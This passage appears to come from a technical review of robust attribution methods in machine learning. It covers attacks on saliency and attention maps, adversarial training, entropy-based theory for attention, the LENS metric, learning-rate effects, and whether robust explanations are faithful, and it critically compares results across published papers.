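The gains are best treated as provisional. On Hallmarks of Cancer, FAR's search gave the change in the attribution map a weight of 85% and took its words from the same language model as the test attack. Some of FAR's lead over adversarial training may therefore come from training on a near copy of the test. Ivankay and colleagues also report no FAR result for MIMIC-III, the dataset with by far the longest texts. They don't explain why, but they describe FAR's memory use as a bottleneck.

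The third reason is that a replacement word can fit its context and still change the meaning. In one review, the attack on the FAR model replaced "sexual dysfunction" with "nerve dysfunction", a different side effect, yet the clinical similarity score was still 0.93. A good explanation might have to change here, but the training penalises any change to it.

### Attention maps and their entropy

In a transformer, each attention layer computes new values for a token by mixing information from all tokens. The layer compares the token's query vector with the key vector of every token, and the softmax function turns these comparisons into positive mixing weights that add up to 1. People often read these weights as attribution scores because the network has already computed them.

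Attention weights can be attacked too. BERT has 144 sets of them, twelve in each of its twelve layers. Ivankay and colleagues attacked each set separately and found that those in later layers tended to be more fragile.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, a preprint from May 2026, argues that softmax attention maps need a theory of their own, based on entropy instead of curvature. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

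Ent(A) = −Σᵢ Aᵢ log Aᵢ.

Entropy is 0 if one token receives all the weight and log T if T tokens share it equally. Let Ent_min be the lowest entropy that a layer can reach, and define its sensitivity as

R(A) = max ‖A′ − A‖₂, over all attacked maps A′ with entropy above Ent_min.

The proposition is that R falls as Ent_min rises. The proof is that raising Ent_min removes the most concentrated maps from the set an attacker can choose from, so the largest distance between any two remaining maps cannot grow.

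With two tokens and a minimum entropy of 0, an attack could move the weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. With a minimum of 0.5, the most uneven maps allowed are about (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), which are 0.85 apart. With a minimum of log 2, the only map allowed is (0.5, 0.5). An attack can't change it, but it is useless because it gives both tokens the same score.

The preprint then uses a 2023 result by Zhai and colleagues, in which the minimum entropy scales as

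Tσ·e^(−σσₓ),

where σ measures the size of the query and key weights and σₓ the size of the layer's input. With σₓ = 1, doubling σ from 5 to 10 makes this expression about 74 times smaller. Training that enlarges these weights, for example with a high learning rate, can therefore permit much larger changes in attention even while it smooths the gradients.

The proposition gives only an upper limit on an attack's effect, and the actual effect on a particular network may be smaller. A layer that can produce very concentrated maps may still respond little to small input changes. The proposition is therefore compatible with the *DARE* results, where FAR made attention more stable although it penalised only changes in IG.

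### Replacing softmax with kernel attention

The preprint tests whether normalisation is the obstacle by replacing softmax(QKᵀ) with φ(K)φ(Qᵀ), where Q and K hold the queries and keys and φ is GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU. The weights then no longer have to add up to 1. The table shows the sensitivity of attention maps for ViT-B/16, an image transformer, on Imagenette (lower is better). The attack compares maps scaled to length 1, as in the preprint's gradient test. Rollout and flow trace attention through all the layers, and the last kind of map combines attention with gradients.

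| Attention | Training | Last layer | Layer average | Rollout | Flow | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Natural | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| | Gradient penalty | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| | Adversarial | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| | High learning rate | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Kernel | Natural | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
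| | Gradient penalty | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| | High learning rate | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the gradient penalty and the high learning rate (the preprint's method for steadying gradients) made three of the five maps two to four times as sensitive. Both also lowered the average entropy from 5.26 to about 5.03, as the theory suggests. Adversarial training helped slightly, with an average entropy of 5.27. The maximum for 196 image patches is 5.28, so even the naturally trained network spread its attention almost evenly, which left little in its maps for an attack to rearrange.

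With kernel attention, the high learning rate improved three of the five maps, which the preprint presents as evidence that removing normalisation restores the benefit. But the gradient penalty still made four of the five maps worse, so normalisation can't be the only obstacle. The kernel network with a high learning rate was also still more sensitive than the ordinary softmax network on every map except flow, so someone who only wants stable attention maps would have no reason to switch to kernel attention.

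Results on smaller images are mixed too. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate improved three of the five maps with softmax attention and four with kernel attention. On STL-10, which has little training data, it made four of the five kernel-attention maps worse. The preprint attributes this to overfitting.

The choice of φ also matters. When GELU was replaced with ReLU, a shifted version of the similar function ELU, or cosine similarity, more concentrated attention again went with higher sensitivity. The preprint has no firm explanation for this and calls removing normalisation necessary but not sufficient. A simpler remedy would be to raise the softmax temperature, which evens out the weights, but this blurs the map and can reduce accuracy if done after training.

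All of these transformers classified images and were trained from scratch, on datasets no larger than Imagenette and CIFAR-10. The proposition also assumes a fixed number of tokens, but texts vary in length. The largest practical obstacle is that a network with kernel attention can't reuse the weights of a pretrained softmax model. All three classifiers in *DARE* started from such weights, partly because medical datasets are often too small to train a transformer from scratch.

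## Do the reported gains survive a common test?

Most papers on robust attributions compare a new method with natural training, adversarial training and one or two competing methods, using their own networks and attack settings. Scores from different papers therefore can't be ranked together. Even within a paper, a result can depend on the initial weights, the attack's softplus setting and the overlap measure. A comparison from May 2026 ran the same test on seven ways of training a network. Raising the learning rate did about as well as an explicit penalty, but the comparison left out the best-known attribution penalties.

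### One dataset, three baselines

Three groups tested natural and adversarial training on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. All three attacked IG maps, let each colour value change by about 8/255, and compared the top 100 features.

| Paper | Top-k, natural → adversarial | Tau, natural → adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 54.16% → 68.85% | 0.6790 → 0.7520 |
| Singh and colleagues | 68.74% → 86.13% | 0.7648 → 0.8842 |
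| Ivankay and colleagues | 39% → 72% | 0.19 → 0.64 |

Naturally trained models in one paper score about as high as adversarially trained models in another. The gain from adversarial training also varies, from 15 to 33 points of top-k intersection.

The length of the attack can't explain the differences. Ivankay and colleagues used only 7 steps and the other two groups used 50, so their attack should have done less damage, yet their natural network has by far the lowest scores. Accuracy doesn't explain the differences either, since that network and Chen and colleagues' network both classify about 98.5% of the images correctly. The remaining possible explanations are the architecture, the details of training, the choice of test images and the way each attack approximates second derivatives, but nobody has varied these one at a time.

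The ranking of the methods depends on the baseline. The table shows each method's GTSRB score minus each baseline's score, with both scores taken from the paper that introduced the method.

| Method | Top-k intersection | Gain over natural training | Gain over adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG-SUM-NORM | 74.04% | 20 points | 5 points |
| ART | 91.96% | 23 points | 6 points |
| AAT | 75% | 36 points | 3 points |
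| AdvAAT | 84% | 45 points | 12 points |

ART has the highest score, but AdvAAT has the largest gain over both natural and adversarial training. AAT's gain ranks second over natural training and last over adversarial training. The gains aren't a fair measure either, because ART's natural network started at 68.74%, which left only 31 points to gain.

Later papers make this harder to see by copying the scores of competing methods. In their GTSRB results, Ivankay and colleagues list ART's 92% with a score of 39% for natural training, which suggests a gain of 53 points instead of 23. They mark the copied figures with an asterisk, but those figures come from other networks and attacks. On MNIST, their 76% for AAT refers to the top 50 pixels, while the 72% they copied for IG-SUM-NORM refers to the top 100. Two unrelated maps would share about 6% of their top 50 pixels by chance and 13% of their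 top 100.

Retraining competing methods avoids this problem and can change the results. When Wang and Kong retrained ART and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ART lost its large lead in top-k intersection.

### Initial weights and the attack's softplus setting

Two networks with the same architecture, training data and accuracy can differ greatly in attribution robustness. Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of random initial weights and attacked their input-gradient maps. The He and Glorot schemes in the table are standard and scale the initial weights to the size of each layer. Each cell gives the top-k intersection, then tau.

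| Initial weights | Natural | Adversarial | AAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch default | 23%, 0.20 | 35%, 0.05 | 39%, 0.28 |
| Normal, standard deviation 0.1 | 9%, 0.03 | 21%, 0.02 | 30%, 0.18 |
| Uniform, −0.1 to 0.1 | 18%, 0.13 | 40%, 0.08 | 33%, 0.24 |
| He uniform | 13%, 0.08 | 12%, 0.01 | 38%, 0.24 |
| He normal | 10%, 0.06 | 11%, 0.01 | 36%, 0.24 |
| Glorot uniform | 27%, 0.19 | 21%, 0.45 | 38%, 0.27 |
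| Glorot normal | 26%, 0.20 | 37%, 0.55 | 39%, 0.28 |

All 21 networks had accuracies between 98.3% and 99.2%, but the top-k intersection of the adversarially trained networks ranged from 11% to 40%. That spread is wider than most of the gains papers report for new methods. Adversarial training did no better than natural training with He uniform initial weights, but with plain uniform weights it more than doubled the intersection and beat AAT. Tau was lower after adversarial training than after natural training for five of the seven initialization schemes, and much higher for the two Glorot schemes.

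AAT was steadier, at 30% to 39%, and had the highest intersection for six of the seven schemes. This is better evidence for AAT than a single comparison would be. But each scheme has only one result, so the spread may partly reflect chance differences between runs. IG maps may also vary less than these gradient maps, because IG averages many gradients.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack's softplus parameter β. When Ivankay and colleagues varied β on the same naturally trained MNIST network, the top-k intersection changed considerably. At extreme values, the second derivatives vanished and the attack no longer found damaging perturbations.

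For a neuron with an input of 0.5, the second derivative of softplus is 0.235 with β = 1 and 0.066 with β = 10. With β = 100 it is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰, which 32-bit arithmetic typically rounds to zero, so the attacker has almost no gradient to follow if most neurons are this far from their kinks. A tiny β fails for a different reason. With β = 0.01, the second derivative is about 0.0025 whether the neuron is at its kink or well away from it, so the attacker can't tell which kinks are within reach.

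A poorly chosen β can make the attack fail, so that the network looks robust. An evaluator can guard against this by running the attack with several values of β and keeping the most damaging result for each image. This is legitimate because β affects only the search for the perturbation.

### Shifts to a neighbouring pixel

Top-k intersection counts a pixel as lost even if its importance has only moved to a neighbouring pixel. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (AAAI 2024) that this makes attributions look more fragile than they are. They point out that, with this metric, random noise can appear to be as strong an attack as an optimised perturbation.

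Their alternative, LENS (short for locality-sensitive), accepts near misses. Let S be the set of top k pixels before the attack and T the set after it. N_w(S) contains every pixel inside a square window of width 2w + 1 around some pixel in S, so w = 1 adds the eight direct neighbours. The two main measures are

w-LENS-prec@k = |S ∩ N_w(T)| / k

w-LENS-recall@k = |T ∩ N_w(S)| / k.

The first LENS measure is the share of the original top pixels that have a new top pixel within w pixels, and the second is the share of new top pixels that lie within w pixels of an original one. With w = 0, both equal top-k intersection. Suppose the top three pixels in a row of ten move from positions 2, 5 and 8 to positions 3, 6 and 9. The top-3 intersection is 0%, but both LENS measures with w = 1 are 100%. For Kendall's tau, Kamath and colleagues replace each score with the average over the window around it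 and then compare the rankings.

They also change which pixels represent the map. The highest scores often crowd into one small area, so a small shift can displace many of them at once. A greedy procedure instead picks the highest-scored pixel, rules out the others in its window, and repeats with those that remain until it has k pixels. For one Flower image, ordinary top-1,000 intersection after an attack was 14%. LENS recall with w = 2 was 40%, and with the spread-out pixels it was 95%.

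On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, naturally trained networks under attack had a LENS precision above 90% with w = 1, compared with a top-k intersection of about 40%. Part of this increase is automatic, because larger windows also raise the score of unrelated maps. If 100 pixels are scattered at random over an MNIST image, their windows cover about 70% of it. With k = 1,000 and w = 3 on a 224 × 224 photograph, the windows cover about 62%, whereas top-k intersection would be 2% by chance. A LENS score of 75% on such a photograph could therefore be much weaker evidence of stability than it seems. Real maps are not random scatters, so the exact chance score differs from image to image.

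Kamath and colleagues support the new measures with a survey that showed people a Flower image and two maps, from before and after a perturbation. They report that 70.37% of the responses agreed with LENS and 29.63% with top-k intersection. But they counted a response for top-k only if the participant preferred the original map, and for LENS if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the perturbed map. Someone who chose between the two maps by coin toss would have supported LENS half the time, so the survey is weak evidence about which measure matches human judgement.

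Kamath and colleagues also redesigned the top-k attack to lower LENS precision directly, but the new attack did less damage than the old one on both measures. This may mean that large shifts are hard to cause or, as they interpret it, that nobody has found a good attack on LENS yet.

LENS changes how large the problem appears more than it changes how the training methods rank. On the four datasets that Chen and colleagues used, adversarial training and IG-SUM-NORM still gave more robust IG maps than natural training did. The ImageNet results are less clear. Each cell of the table gives the result for a naturally trained ResNet-50 first, then for an adversarially trained one. LENS uses w = 3.

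| Map | Top-k intersection | LENS | LENS, spread-out pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 38% → 17% | 79% → 72% | 83% → 80% |
| DeepLIFT | 29% → 56% | 76% → 97% | 85% → 90% |
| IG | 26% → 19% | 71% → 73% | 84% → 86% |

Kamath and colleagues conclude that the advantage of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets. Their DeepLIFT results contradict this, and their IG results are mixed, since adversarial training lowers top-k intersection by 7 points but raises LENS by 2. They also tested with random pixel changes instead of an attack. Under an optimised attack on Restricted ImageNet, Ivankay and colleagues found that adversarial training raised top-k intersection from 8% to 81%. The ImageNet result is therefore a warning about gradient and IG maps under noise, but it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to protect large networks from attacks.

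LENS also needs features with neighbours, so it makes sense for photographs. But the columns of a table have no natural order, and swapping two neighbouring words in an explanation of text can change its meaning.

### Seven methods on Imagenette

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* compares seven ways of training a network on the ten classes of Imagenette, using the same attack on the input gradient for each. Sensitivity is the distance between the original and attacked maps after scaling both to length 1, so lower is better. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 35° between the two maps, and 0.10 to about 6°. Sharpness-aware minimisation resembles adversarial training, but trains against small changes to the weights instead of the input.

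| Method | ResNet-50: accuracy, sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Base learning rate | 77%, 0.61 | 67%, 0.11 |
| Explicit penalty | 84%, 0.11 | 74%, 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78%, 0.21 | 68%, 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79%, 0.30 | 66%, 0.10 |
| Softplus from the start | 75%, 0.10 | 63%, 0.07 |
| Softplus swapped in after training | 10%, 0.00 | 59%, 0.06 |
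| Large learning rate | 83%, 0.10 | 73%, 0.07 |

On the ResNet-50, the large learning rate, the explicit penalty and using softplus from the start were about equally robust, with no statistically significant difference. Unlike the penalty, the large learning rate needs no extra computation. It also raised accuracy by 6 points over the base learning rate.

Replacing ReLU with softplus after training made the maps perfectly stable but reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. Dombrowski and colleagues' original defence avoids this loss by keeping the ReLU network for predictions, but its maps would come from a softplus copy that can't classify the images.

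The preprint's overall ranking obscures this failure because it adds up each method's ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, computation and number of settings to tune. The network at chance level ranks above the base network on this total, so the individual columns are more informative.

The choice of learning rates favours the preprint's own method, which is to train at a large learning rate. Several of the alternatives diverged at high rates, so the researchers fixed a lower base rate at which all of them could train and tuned only the setting specific to each one. A penalty or softplus network might do better with its own best learning rate.

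The attack may also have been too weak on some of the networks. To avoid choosing β, the preprint computes maps from the logarithm of the predicted probability instead of the class score. The softmax gives this quantity non-zero second derivatives even in a ReLU network, but, as in SSR's formula, these derivatives don't reflect the kinks of the ReLUs. In a softplus network, they capture all the curvature. Equal sensitivities of 0.10 may therefore mean that the softplus network withstood an attack with more complete information about its curvature.

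The perturbations were also small, with a Euclidean length of at most 1 after the researchers scaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of 1. If the original standard deviation was about a quarter of the pixel range, changing every value by 8/255 would give a perturbation nearly fifty times as long. Judging by the computation listed for it, adversarial training seems to have used only one attack step per update, so it was probably weaker than the PGD version in earlier papers.

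### Why a large learning rate might help

The preprint calls the effect implicit curvature regularisation because the learning rate limits curvature without a penalty in the loss. The argument has two parts, one about the weights and one about the input.

A large learning rate keeps training away from solutions where the loss curves sharply as the weights change. For a single weight w with loss ½λw², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηλ. If λ = 30 and η = 0.05, the factor is −0.5 and w shrinks towards the minimum. If η = 0.1, the factor is −2 and w grows at every step. At this larger rate, training can settle only where the curvature is below 2/η = 20. Researchers call the regime close to this limit the edge of stability.

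The chain rule connects the weights to the input. Suppose the first layer computes Wx, and let g be the gradient of a class score with respect to Wx. The gradient with respect to the weights has length ‖g‖·‖x‖, and the gradient with respect to the input has length at most ‖g‖·‖W‖. Therefore

‖input gradient‖ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖) · ‖weight gradient‖.

If ‖W‖ is 5 and ‖x‖ is 10, the input gradient is at most half as long as the weight gradient. Each later layer gives a similar limit, and the preprint combines them in the quantity

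c(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ₋₁‖² / (‖θₗ‖² · ‖∇ₓhₗ₋₁‖²),

where θₗ stands for the weights of layer l and hₗ₋₁ for the values that enter it. The larger c(x) is, the more tightly small weight gradients limit the input gradient. Near convergence, the curvature of the loss consists mainly of products of such gradients, for the weights and the input alike, so a limit on one carries over to the other. The preprint's proposition states that, on average over the randomness of training, the larger of two learning rates leads to an input Hessian whose largest eigenvalue is no greater, up to approximation. It relies on three assumptions, which the experiments meet only in part:

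- Training runs at a constant learning rate and is stable and close to convergence. In the experiments the learning rate decayed, and training stopped once the loss had fallen to a chosen threshold.
- The loss is twice continuously differentiable in the weights and the input. This is not true of a ReLU network, and most of the tested networks used ReLU.
- c(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises. If it did, flatter weights would not guarantee a flatter response to the input. The researchers checked this on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where c(x) rose with the learning rate, most clearly late in training.

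On the same small network, higher learning rates lowered the maps' sensitivity well before convergence, so the effect doesn't seem to need the first assumption. A larger gap between the theorem and the table is that the proposition limits curvature in absolute terms, while sensitivity measures how far the map turns. If a higher learning rate shortened the gradient and reduced its curvature by the same factor, the map would turn as far as before. The theorem therefore makes the measured drop from 0.61 to 0.10 plausible but does not predict it.

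Training vision transformers was unstable when the whole network used a large learning rate. The researchers traced this to the final classification layer, where the curvature grows with the squared length of the input vector, which tends to be long in transformers. They gave this layer one-tenth of the learning rate used for the rest of the network.

If the learning rate matters this much, it could have distorted earlier comparisons. In their CIFAR-10 and GTSRB experiments, Ivankay and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for natural training, 0.001 for adversarial training and 0.0001 for AAT and AdvAAT. By the preprint's argument, the higher rate should have favoured the natural networks, so a high learning rate is unlikely to explain the gains of the other methods. But the theory doesn't apply exactly, because it covers plain stochastic gradient descent, while these networks used the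 Adam optimiser and the robust ones started from naturally trained weights.

The Imagenette comparison doesn't show how the earlier methods rank, because the only explicit penalty it included was the old one on the length of the input gradient. It did not include IG-NORM, ART or the FAR methods, so it is unknown whether they would beat a well-chosen learning rate on the same network under the same attack.

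## Are robust attributions also faithful?

A robust attribution map can still be wrong about what the network uses, and the risk depends on how a method achieves robustness. A method that changes only the explanation can hide instability that the network still has, while changing the network can make its behaviour steadier. In tests from 2021, the gradients of adversarially trained networks picked out informative pixels much better than those of naturally trained ones.

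### A map that never changes

Robust attributions can be unfaithful. If a program returns the same heatmap for every image, its top-k intersection is 100% under any perturbation, but the heatmap contains no information about the network. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses such a constant explanation to show that stability doesn't imply faithfulness. A faithful attribution can also be unstable, because any correct explanation of an unstable network must be unstable.

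The nearly constant grid patterns in Anani and colleagues' certification experiments came close to this case. They were highly robust but located objects no better than chance.

A function of one variable shows why it matters whether a method changes the network or the explanation:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(200x).

The output rises steadily apart from a small ripple, but the gradient, 1 + 2cos(200x), swings from 3 to −1 over a distance of about 0.016. If training removes the ripple, the network becomes f(x) = x and its gradient is 1 everywhere, which is stable and correct. SmoothGrad also brings the attribution close to 1 by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, but the ripple remains in the network. The table shows how adding more noise changes the averaged gradient.

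| Noise σ | Lipschitz constant of the map | Largest error compared with the true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 243 | 0.79 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 1.73 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 2.00 |

### When robustness costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, so a robust model's explanations are robust without any extra step. When a model isn't robust, they combine it with a kernel, a smoothing function, and prove that this makes the explanations strictly more robust.

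SmoothGrad may make an attribution map less faithful as it makes it more robust. Its map is the exact gradient of a model whose output is averaged over noisy copies of the input, but the user receives predictions from the original model. Tan and Tian prove that SmoothGrad involves a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness, and report supporting experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures.

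Robust predictions alone don't guarantee stable attribution maps, as the SVHN result of Singh and colleagues showed, so the claim that robustness comes automatically needs qualifying.

Later papers describe a similar loss of faithfulness. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) finds that stronger smoothing makes maps less faithful to the plain gradient but more stable, meaning they depend less on the randomness of training. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) describes SmoothGrad as explaining a substitute that lacks the original network's fine detail.

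Treating the plain gradient as the truth is a choice, however. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), by Yeh and colleagues, instead measures how badly a map predicts the change in the output under a chosen set of perturbations. In the example function, the gradient at x = 0 is 3 and the smoothed gradient is about 1. Which of them predicts better depends on the size of the change:

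| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by the smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.300 | 0.100 |

The smoothed gradient is worse for the tiny change and much better for the larger one. This explains why Tan and Tian's result doesn't contradict Yeh and colleagues, who report that appropriately lowering an explanation's sensitivity also improves its fidelity. Yeh and colleagues also prove that an explanation much more sensitive than the model must be unfaithful somewhere nearby. Excess sensitivity is therefore a warning sign, but the bound can't be used to detect a map that is the same for every input, because its sensitivity is zero.

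The choice of measure also matters in *Is your explanation stable?* (2022), which introduces a stabilising method called MeTFA. For two existing attribution methods, MeTFA slightly worsened standard scores that track the prediction as pixels are added or removed in order of importance, but it clearly improved the paper's own "robust" versions of such scores. Sarpong and Commey note that benchmark studies reach incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is most faithful.

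### Masking pixels and retraining

Shah and colleagues tested whether the pixels with the largest gradients are the informative ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, takes four steps.

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's score.
2. Make two masked copies of the dataset. One keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and the other only the bottom k%. All other pixels become zero.
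3. Train a new network with the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the second network's test accuracy from the first's.

If the retrained networks reach 70% accuracy with the top-ranked pixels and 55% with the bottom-ranked ones, DiffROAR is 15 points. A random ranking gives zero on average. Retraining is necessary because the original network was not trained on masked images and might fail on them for that reason alone.

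For naturally trained networks, the ranking was often uninformative or misleading. It was informative for a fully connected network on SVHN, but on Fashion-MNIST it was no better than random for most values of k. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, which means the pixels with the smallest gradients helped the new network more than those with the largest.

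Adversarial training made the ranking of pixels by gradient size informative on all four datasets, and a larger training budget widened the gap between top and bottom pixels. On SVHN with k = 10%, adversarially trained networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than naturally trained ones. Ranking pixels by the signed gradient, from most positive to most negative, failed for both kinds of network.

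DiffROAR assumes that the new network learns the same features as the original, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge as its main limitation. The shape of the mask may also reveal the class. Adversarially trained networks often have gradients that trace the object's outline, so the positions of the remaining pixels could help the new network even if their values didn't.

### A dataset with a known answer

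To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they know where the useful information is. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other a square pattern unrelated to the class. Natural and adversarial training both gave 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction.

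The gradients of the naturally trained networks nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the highlighting of both blocks feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one image also marks places where the digit appears in other images. The leakage disappeared when they put the digit at the top of every image.

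They prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Suppose an input has ten features. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which gives the class, and all the others are zero. Among infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin whose gradient is equally large for all of the first five features, even though only one of them gives the class of any particular input.

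The sum of the first five features is a simple classifier of this type. If the second feature is 1 and the other four are 0, the sum is 1, and its gradient is 1 for each of the five. But an attacker who lowers every feature by 0.35 reduces the sum to −0.75 and flips the prediction. A robust classifier can prevent this by ignoring values between −0.35 and 0.35, which makes the gradient zero for the four absent features. In the experiment, a network trained to resist changes of 0.35 highlighted only the feature that was present.

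The leaking gradient still measures sensitivity accurately, because raising an absent feature would change the sum. It misleads only a user who wants to know which parts of this input produced the score. IG with a zero baseline would give the four absent features attributions of zero, because their values equal the baseline. Adversarial training also removes the discrepancy, but by making the network insensitive to small changes in absent features.

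These experiments support adversarial training, but they don't cover attribution penalties such as IG-NORM. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) also reports that making classifiers more robust, together with training guided by explanations, improved faithfulness scores. The paper describes the link as empirical and cautions that its measures are not comprehensive.

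*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, and that their shared findings should reveal common themes in a model's behaviour. But agreement between methods is useful evidence only if the methods don't share a flaw. For example, two methods that both favour the centre of the picture would agree whatever the network did.

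### Gradients that look meaningful

Real images occupy a thin surface in the input space. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* argues that the gradients of robust networks resemble objects because these networks respond less to changes that lead off this surface than to changes along it.

The paper proves that, for very small random noise, the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the data surface equals the share of the mean squared output change that comes from off-surface noise. Suppose the data vary only along the first of two axes and the gradient is (3, 1). Noise of equal strength along both axes changes the output by a mean square proportional to 3² + 1² = 10, of which the off-surface part contributes 1, so both shares are 10%. If training lowers them to zero, the gradient points in a direction in which real images differ from each other.

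The paper then separates each image into a signal, which is informative about the class, and a distractor, which is statistically independent of the class. In a picture of a cat, the background might be the distractor. The paper proves that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely within the signal. In its experiments, networks that were more robust off the surface had gradients more similar to those of generative image models. The paper uses this similarity to measure how closely gradients resemble what people perceive. Excessive robustness has different effects on this resemblance and on accuracy.

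Even under this theory, a plausible-looking map isn't evidence of faithfulness. If a network recognises seabirds by the water around them, a map that outlines the bird would look convincing but be wrong. If water predicts the class in the training data, it counts as signal under the paper's definition, so the best classifier for those data may use it.

The paper notes that some explanation methods produce visually striking maps that don't depend on the model. Shah and colleagues cite earlier tests in which the maps from several methods, including Guided Backpropagation and IG, didn't change when researchers randomised the model or the labels.

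### Human alignment and spurious correlations

Chen and colleagues suggested in 2019 that training for robust attributions also makes attribution maps more aligned with human perception. They reasoned that a network trained to predict correctly and keep its attributions stable will learn features that are both predictive and invariant. In their example, a picture of a windflower, 0.1% of the top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000 after an attack with natural training, compared with 58.8% with IG-NORM and 60.1% with IG-SUM-NORM. These figures measure stability and don't show whether people would choose the same pixels.

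Singh and colleagues later measured how accurately gradient maps locate birds, and found that maps from a different method, ART, did better than those from adversarial training. But ART trains the gradient to resemble the image, so some of this alignment comes directly from the training objective.

Chen and colleagues also thought their penalty could plausibly help remove spurious correlations, since a network should not be able to attribute its predictions to such correlations reliably. But a linear model can do this. The gradient of x₁ + 10x₂ is the same at every input, so the attribution map is perfectly robust even if x₂ is a spurious feature that makes the model fail in a new population.

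The penalty might still discourage weak spurious features. For one-layer networks, IG-NORM with λ = 1 is the same as adversarial training, which, by the bound of Chalasani and colleagues, shrinks the weight of a feature whose average association with the label is below ε. A faint watermark could lose its influence this way, but a bright marker that a hospital prints on most scans of ill patients could keep it, because the bound depends on the strength of the association, not its cause. A faithful and stable map would then help an auditor find the marker, but training would not have removed its influence.

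Chen and colleagues called for further research on this question, but their four datasets had no planted spurious feature that could test it. BlockMNIST can't test it either, because its square pattern doesn't predict the class, so the network has no reason to rely on it. A direct test would be to plant a cue that predicts the class only during training, then measure both accuracy and the cue's importance in the maps.

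### What users find convincing

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) adds a layer that blurs a network's internal features during adversarial training. In a study of 65 people, participants rated the resulting attribution maps as more sufficient and trustworthy. The method avoids SmoothGrad's mismatch between the map and the model because the blur is part of the network that makes the predictions.

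The ratings don't measure faithfulness, since participants can't see which pixels the network uses. Bhusal and colleagues checked faithfulness separately with a pixel-removal test and report no loss. But the networks' accuracy on Imagenette fell from 96.3% with natural training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with the added blur. The comparison of maps used only images that all three networks classified correctly, so it leaves out the many images that the two less accurate networks got wrong.

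They also found that adversarial training worsened relative output stability, a ratio that compares the change in a map with the change in the class scores. The blur improved this measure, but it remained worse than with natural training for both input gradients and IG on all three datasets. However, the ratio can rise even when the map becomes more stable. For example, if training reduces the change in the map from 0.4 to 0.3 and the change in the scores from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.

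A stricter user study would test whether the maps help people make better decisions. Shah and colleagues cite two earlier experiments of this kind, neither of which tested robust training. In one, explanations did not improve people's accuracy on classification tasks. In the other, participants failed to identify defective models using attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions.
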